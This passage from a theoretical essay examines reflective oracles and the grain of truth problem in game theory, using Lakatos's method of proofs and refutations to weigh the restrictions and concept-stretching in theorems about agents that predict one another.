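The rule doesn't mention liar machines either. If it allowed random answers only when a machine asks about itself and reverses the answer, it would fail for some pairs of machines. Suppose A outputs the oracle's answer to (B, 1/2), and B outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to (A, 1/2). Neither machine asks about itself. If B outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, A must output 1, so B must output 0, a contradiction. If the probability is below 1/2, A must output 0, so B must output 1, again a contradiction. Both machines must therefore output 1 with probability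 exactly 1/2, which requires random answers. This pair is the game Matching Pennies, which the general rule already covers.

The loss is small in one sense, since a machine that always halts has only one threshold at which the answer may be random. But exact ties occur at that threshold, so players can't recognise them. Leike and colleagues add that the randomness removes enough information that the oracle can't decide which programs halt.

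### Machines that never halt

A Bayesian mixture needs a list of its hypotheses, and no program can list exactly the machines that always halt, so the mixture can't simply leave out machines that run forever. Kusum describes how ordinary Solomonoff induction gets around this by admitting hypotheses that lose probability as a sequence grows, but this makes its forecasts uncomputable. A reflective oracle assigns the missing probability, so the mixture can include every machine and its forecasts remain computable with the oracle.

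The proof therefore requires some completion, but no particular one. Wyeth and colleagues note that machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions. For instance, two programs that run for ever behave identically, but the oracle may complete one as "always heads" and the other as "always tails". A policy in the class can thus depend on its program's code as well as the program's behaviour. This is odd but fairly harmless, because a machine that always produces an action keeps its own probabilities, and the arbitrary completions only add hypotheses to the class.

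Completion is also less essential than random answers. The single-predictor oracle of Meulemans and colleagues gives a grain of truth without completion, but needs limits on questions and planning horizons instead. Cauchy's and Gergonne's proofs of Euler's formula likewise each need a condition that the other does not.

### One oracle for everyone

In the counterexample, the two players in a coordination game each have their own reflective oracle. One oracle always returns 1, the other always returns 0, and both players get nothing. Requiring the players to share an oracle excludes this case, but that condition is stronger than the proofs require.

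In some one-round games, players don't need to share an oracle. Ordinary Matching Pennies has one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle returns heads to each player with probability 1/2, and two players with different oracles still predict each other's probabilities correctly. The same is true of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where every reflective oracle returns "defect" to both players. The players need to agree on which equilibrium to expect, and they do so automatically when there is only one.

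The learning theorem also holds under a weaker assumption than a common oracle. Its proof uses the common oracle to show that each player's policy is in the class that the other's prior covers. Suppose the players have different oracles, O₁ and O₂, and a machine with either one can reproduce the other's answers with the right probabilities. We can then replace each call to O₂ in player 2's program with a routine that uses O₁. The new program computes the same policy, so that policy is in player 1's class. The same argument works with the players swapped, and the inequality μᵢ(h) ≥ αμ(h) still holds. These players might fail to match in the early rounds of a repeated coordination game, but they would learn to predict each other.

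Lemma-incorporation would produce this weaker condition, because the condition includes only what the broken step requires. It resembles the family of oracles that Kosoy suggested looking for. It is unclear how different two such oracles could be, so the improvement may be slight.

In one-round games with several equilibria, the full condition matters, and it is very strong. Suppose there are twenty versions of the coordination game, in which the payoff for matching on action 0 is 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.69, while the payoff for matching on action 1 is always 1. The agents' questions in each version refer only to one another, so by the stronger existence theorem of 2015, a reflective oracle can lead the players to action 1 in any of the versions and action 0 in the rest. If two oracles made these choices by independent coin flips, the probability that they would agree on all twenty games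 would be about one in a million.

The players can't check whether they share an oracle either, since agreeing on any number of games doesn't guarantee that they will agree on the next. For these games, requiring a shared oracle looks like exception-barring, because it restricts the theorem to cases where it holds without explaining how players would come to share one.

Heitzig's proposed set-valued oracle removes the need to choose among solutions, rather than requiring agents to share the same choice. The Knaster–Tarski theorem gives a smallest solution, whereas Kakutani's theorem proves only that at least one solution exists.

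The liar machine shows the drawback of this approach. Suppose a machine outputs 0 if the reported probabilities are all above 1/2, and 1 otherwise or if there is no report. The calculation starts with no report, which leads to 1. A report of {1} would lead to 0, so the set grows to {0, 1}. Every way of reading {0, 1} leads to 0 or 1, so the calculation stops there. The answer is unique and consistent, but it only leaves both outputs possible. A reflective oracle gives the more useful answer of 1/2, though in other games there are several such answers and it has to choose one.

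### Payoffs, ties and exploration

Foster and Young's counterexample adds a random real number to each payoff. The 2025 theorem excludes this counterexample by requiring computable payoffs. The requirement doesn't mention random payoffs, and the proof needs it because a machine has to calculate the value of each action before it can query the oracle about which is higher.

Requiring computable payoffs is less restrictive if players accept approximate best replies. If the payoffs are arbitrary real numbers, each player can round their own to three decimal places and play a best reply for the rounded payoffs. These are computable, so the theorem applies, and play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game. Rounding changes each payoff by at most 0.0005, so no player can gain more than ε + 0.001 per round by changing policy in the original game. The players also learn to predict each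 other. Foster and Young's result therefore excludes only players who insist on maximising their original payoffs exactly.

Nachbar's evil twins led to the failure of purity, and nobody imposed that failure as a condition. The 2025 theorem does require players to let the oracle break their ties. This restriction is easy to miss because it is part of what "Bayesian player" means there. Lakatos would call it a hidden lemma, like the requirement that edges end in vertices, which was noticed only when the cylinder appeared as a counterexample to Euler's formula for polyhedra.

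A machine can try to imitate a player who always chooses heads in an exact tie by favouring heads whenever the two actions are almost equally good. In one-round Matching Pennies, the first player's machine E₁ outputs 1 with probability q, where q is the probability that the opponent plays heads. Suppose the first player asks the oracle about (E₁, 0.499) instead of (E₁, 1/2). It then plays heads even when tails is slightly better. By the usual argument, the oracle must set q = 0.499 and make the first player choose heads half the time. The first player then wins with probability 0.5, but would win with probability 0.501 by always playing tails.

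The imitation therefore costs one thousandth of a dollar and leaves play close to equilibrium. Only a player who can recognise exact ties causes serious trouble, and no machine with the oracle can recognise them in general. If agents are machines with the oracle, the hidden condition excludes nothing they could have done. The condition is still a loss for decision theory, which counts every best reply as equally rational.

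The last restriction replaces Bayes-optimal players with Thompson samplers when the game is unknown. It addresses the problem of dogmatic priors, which keep two Bayes-optimal players of Matching Pennies in a bad routine forever. Leike and colleagues' theorem requires each player's policy to eventually do nearly as well as possible, and these players' policies do not.

On its own, that condition would be close to assuming the conclusion, like a proof of Euler's formula that removes triangles "in such a way that V − E + F does not alter". It is useful because a separate theorem about single agents shows that Thompson samplers meet it. William Thompson published the method in 1933, so he did not design it for this result.

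But the new theorem is about Thompson samplers, which sometimes make moves that are worse by their own beliefs. A Bayesian would call such moves mistakes. Leike and colleagues say that no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayesian agents in unknown games without further assumptions about the prior. For unknown games, using Thompson sampling therefore replaces the question of whether Bayesian agents converge with a question about a different kind of agent.

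### Banning self-reference or ranking the agents

Forbidding machines to query the oracle about themselves would be a much simpler way to rule out the liar machine, but it would still allow the pair A and B, since each queries the oracle only about the other. The ban would have to cover loops of every length. It would then exclude machines that cause no problem, such as one that outputs the oracle's answer about itself, and machines that the proofs use, such as Q in the 2025 proof, which queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities.

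If we accept these losses and require that no chain of queries return to its starting point or go on forever, we can rank the machines. Those that make no queries have rank 0, and every other machine ranks above all the machines it queries the oracle about. A strict enough ban on self-reference therefore produces a hierarchy in which agents model only weaker agents.

In a hierarchy, an agent can model only lower-ranked agents, so at most one of any two agents can model the other, and neither can if they have equal rank. The best replies to a prior over one level also lie on a higher level, as in Nachbar's result, so adding levels never produces a grain of truth. A hierarchy may be acceptable when an agent's opponents are weaker, but it leaves out the case Binmore described.

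In research on agents that reason about their successors by proving theorems, a reviewer similarly suggested letting the agents trust their successors to any finite depth by repeatedly adding axioms. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that finite approaches help in a sense but miss the underlying problem. He wrote that his colleagues at MIRI were trying to "use the symptom for insight into the underlying ailment". Soares doesn't mention Lakatos, but this is close to the attitude of the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue, who keeps a refuted proof in order to learn from it.

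Reflective oracles let equally powerful agents model each other without contradiction, but only if they all use the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that, with a limit-computable oracle, the reflective class contains everything that ordinary programs can compute, and a machine with a halting oracle can compute everything in the class. In Matching Pennies, a player with a halting oracle could therefore work out a reflective player's move whenever that player was not randomising, and win every such round. The reflective player has no guarantee of learning to predict this stronger opponent.

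| Restriction | From a failed step? | Stated without the counterexample? | What it loses | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers at the threshold | Yes | Yes | Recognising exact ties | Forecasting and calibration |
| Completion | Yes, but another proof avoids it | Yes | A natural reading of machines that never halt | Forecasting with weights 2^(−K) |
| One common oracle | Partly, since learning needs less | Yes | Players who expect different equilibria | Agents that predict themselves |
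| Computable payoffs | Yes | Yes | Exact maximisers with arbitrary real payoffs | Few |
| Ties left to the oracle | Yes, as a hidden lemma | Yes | Deterministic best replies | Few |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Yes | Bayes-optimal play in unknown games | Learning by single agents |
| No questions about oneself | No | No | Machines that the proofs need | None |
| Ranked agents | No | Yes | Modelling between equals | The theory of uncomputable problems |

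### Wider meanings for "agent" and "answer"

Besides these restrictions, the theorems widen the meaning of several terms, which Lakatos calls concept-stretching. An agent is now a machine with an oracle that no program can compute, and a "computable" policy is one that such a machine can compute. An oracle counts as answering even when it flips a coin. Predicting an opponent means knowing the probability of each move. In Lakatos's dialogue the critics usually stretch concepts, but here the defenders do it, as Poinsot did when he redefined "convex" to admit star-shaped solids.

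Binmore's claim was about Turing machines, and it still holds for them. A program that flips coins can defeat any program that tries to compute its probabilities. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) makes this point in a study of trading strategies. Reflective oracles change the model of computation. Adding ordinary randomisation to Turing machines does not make it possible to predict every opponent exactly.

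For a single finite game, though, ordinary machines can manage without the oracle. In the asymmetric Matching Pennies, both players can share a table with two entries, 1/2 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. Each program looks up its own entry and plays heads with that probability. Each can read the other's code, find the exact probability of heads without running it, and confirm that its own policy is a best reply. If prediction means knowing probabilities, these two machines predict each other while both taking part in the game, which Binmore said was impossible. The wider meaning of "answer" is enough here, and the uncomputable oracle becomes necessary when one device has to cover every game and every machine.

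Binmore could reply that looking up an answer in a table isn't reasoning. A call to an oracle also gives the answer in one step, so it leaves out most of the process that he wanted a model of rationality to include.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead start from the perfect Bayesian reasoner of statistics and economics, which they call an unrealistic but tractable first approximation. That concept is older than Binmore's machines and did not require the reasoner to be a Turing machine. On this view, Binmore narrowed the concept by adding that requirement, and the oracle widened it again. Fallenstein and colleagues hope the ideal case will help show which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world they reason about.

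Soares gives a further reason to study the ideal case. Real systems will rely on rules of thumb, he says, but a rule that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that approximations to something workable will work well. Reflective oracles work in theory, yet two programs that approximate the same oracle can stop at different times and act on different answers. The theorems show that a consistent ideal exists, but an account of actual machines would also have to show that approximations to it are consistent with each other.

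### Whether the equilibrium was there from the start

The most serious charge against reflective oracles is circularity. In 1950 John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues used an extension of the same theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, then showed that agents who consult one play a Nash equilibrium. For these agents, the oracle's answers are the equilibrium probabilities. A sceptic could say that the existence proof already builds the equilibrium into the oracle, and the later result only recovers it.

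The argument isn't logically circular. The existence proof never assumes Nash's theorem, though for finite closed sets of questions one can also derive the oracle from Nash's theorem. Both results follow from the same fixed-point theorem, and proving each from the other doesn't make either one empty. The definition of a reflective oracle contains no players, payoffs or best replies, so it doesn't assume the result in the way that a definition of "polyhedron" that included Euler's formula would.

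A reflective oracle guarantees only that its answers are consistent, so whether players reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how they reason. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if the oracle answers that the other cooperates with probability above 1/2. Both cooperate if the oracle answers yes to both and defect if it answers no to both, so the answers are correct in either case. The oracle can also flip a fair coin for each answer. Mutual cooperation is therefore consistent with a reflective oracle, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. The equilibrium in the 2015 theorem comes from the machine E, which holds the other player's probability fixed while comparing two actions.

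The definition is not completely independent of game theory, since mixed policies partly inspired its 2014 version. The fact that it doesn't mention players is therefore weaker evidence than results in areas that nobody had in mind when choosing the definition.

Kusum's calibration theorem is such a result. Suppose a forecaster ξ gives probabilities near 0.7 in many rounds, but only 60 per cent of the bits in those rounds are 1s. We can build a rival that copies ξ everywhere else and says about 0.616 where ξ says 0.7. (The change has to fade in gradually, since no program can recognise a forecast of exactly 0.7.) Measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the rival gains on average

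0.6 ln(0.616/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.384/0.3) ≈ 0.022

in each of these rounds. The rival is in the reflective class, because a machine with the oracle can compute it from ξ's forecasts. Its total lead over ξ can therefore never exceed k ln 2, where k is the length of its description in bits. If k is 100, the bias can last for only about 3,100 such rounds.

This setting has no opponent and no equilibrium, so reflective oracles give a result here that they were not made for, which counts in favor of the concept. Their use in Self-AIXI, which has to predict its own later actions, is another example, since Elliot Catt and colleagues posed that problem without reference to oracles.

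A critic could accept all this and still hold that the solution avoids the original problem. In *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage*, Kosoy argues that any solution has to explain how players settle on one equilibrium, and that reflective oracles seem to "cheat" on this point. The objection is strongest when it also covers learning. Before round 1 of a repeated game, the oracle already has answers for round 1,000 under every possible history, and those answers are consistent with whatever the players will have learned by then. The players do learn, but the probabilities they learn about were fixed before the game began. Economists wanted to know how separate minds come to predict each other, but these players all rely on the same oracle.

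This objection is strongest for games with several equilibria, where the common oracle coordinates the players and no theorem explains that coordination. It is weaker for Matching Pennies, because the one-round game has only one equilibrium and the oracle breaks ties in a way that no player has a reason to resist. The objection does not apply to the 2015 result if that result is read as a reply to the original worry that agents of equal power cannot model one another consistently. The result proves that they can, although it does not show how actual agents would come to do so.
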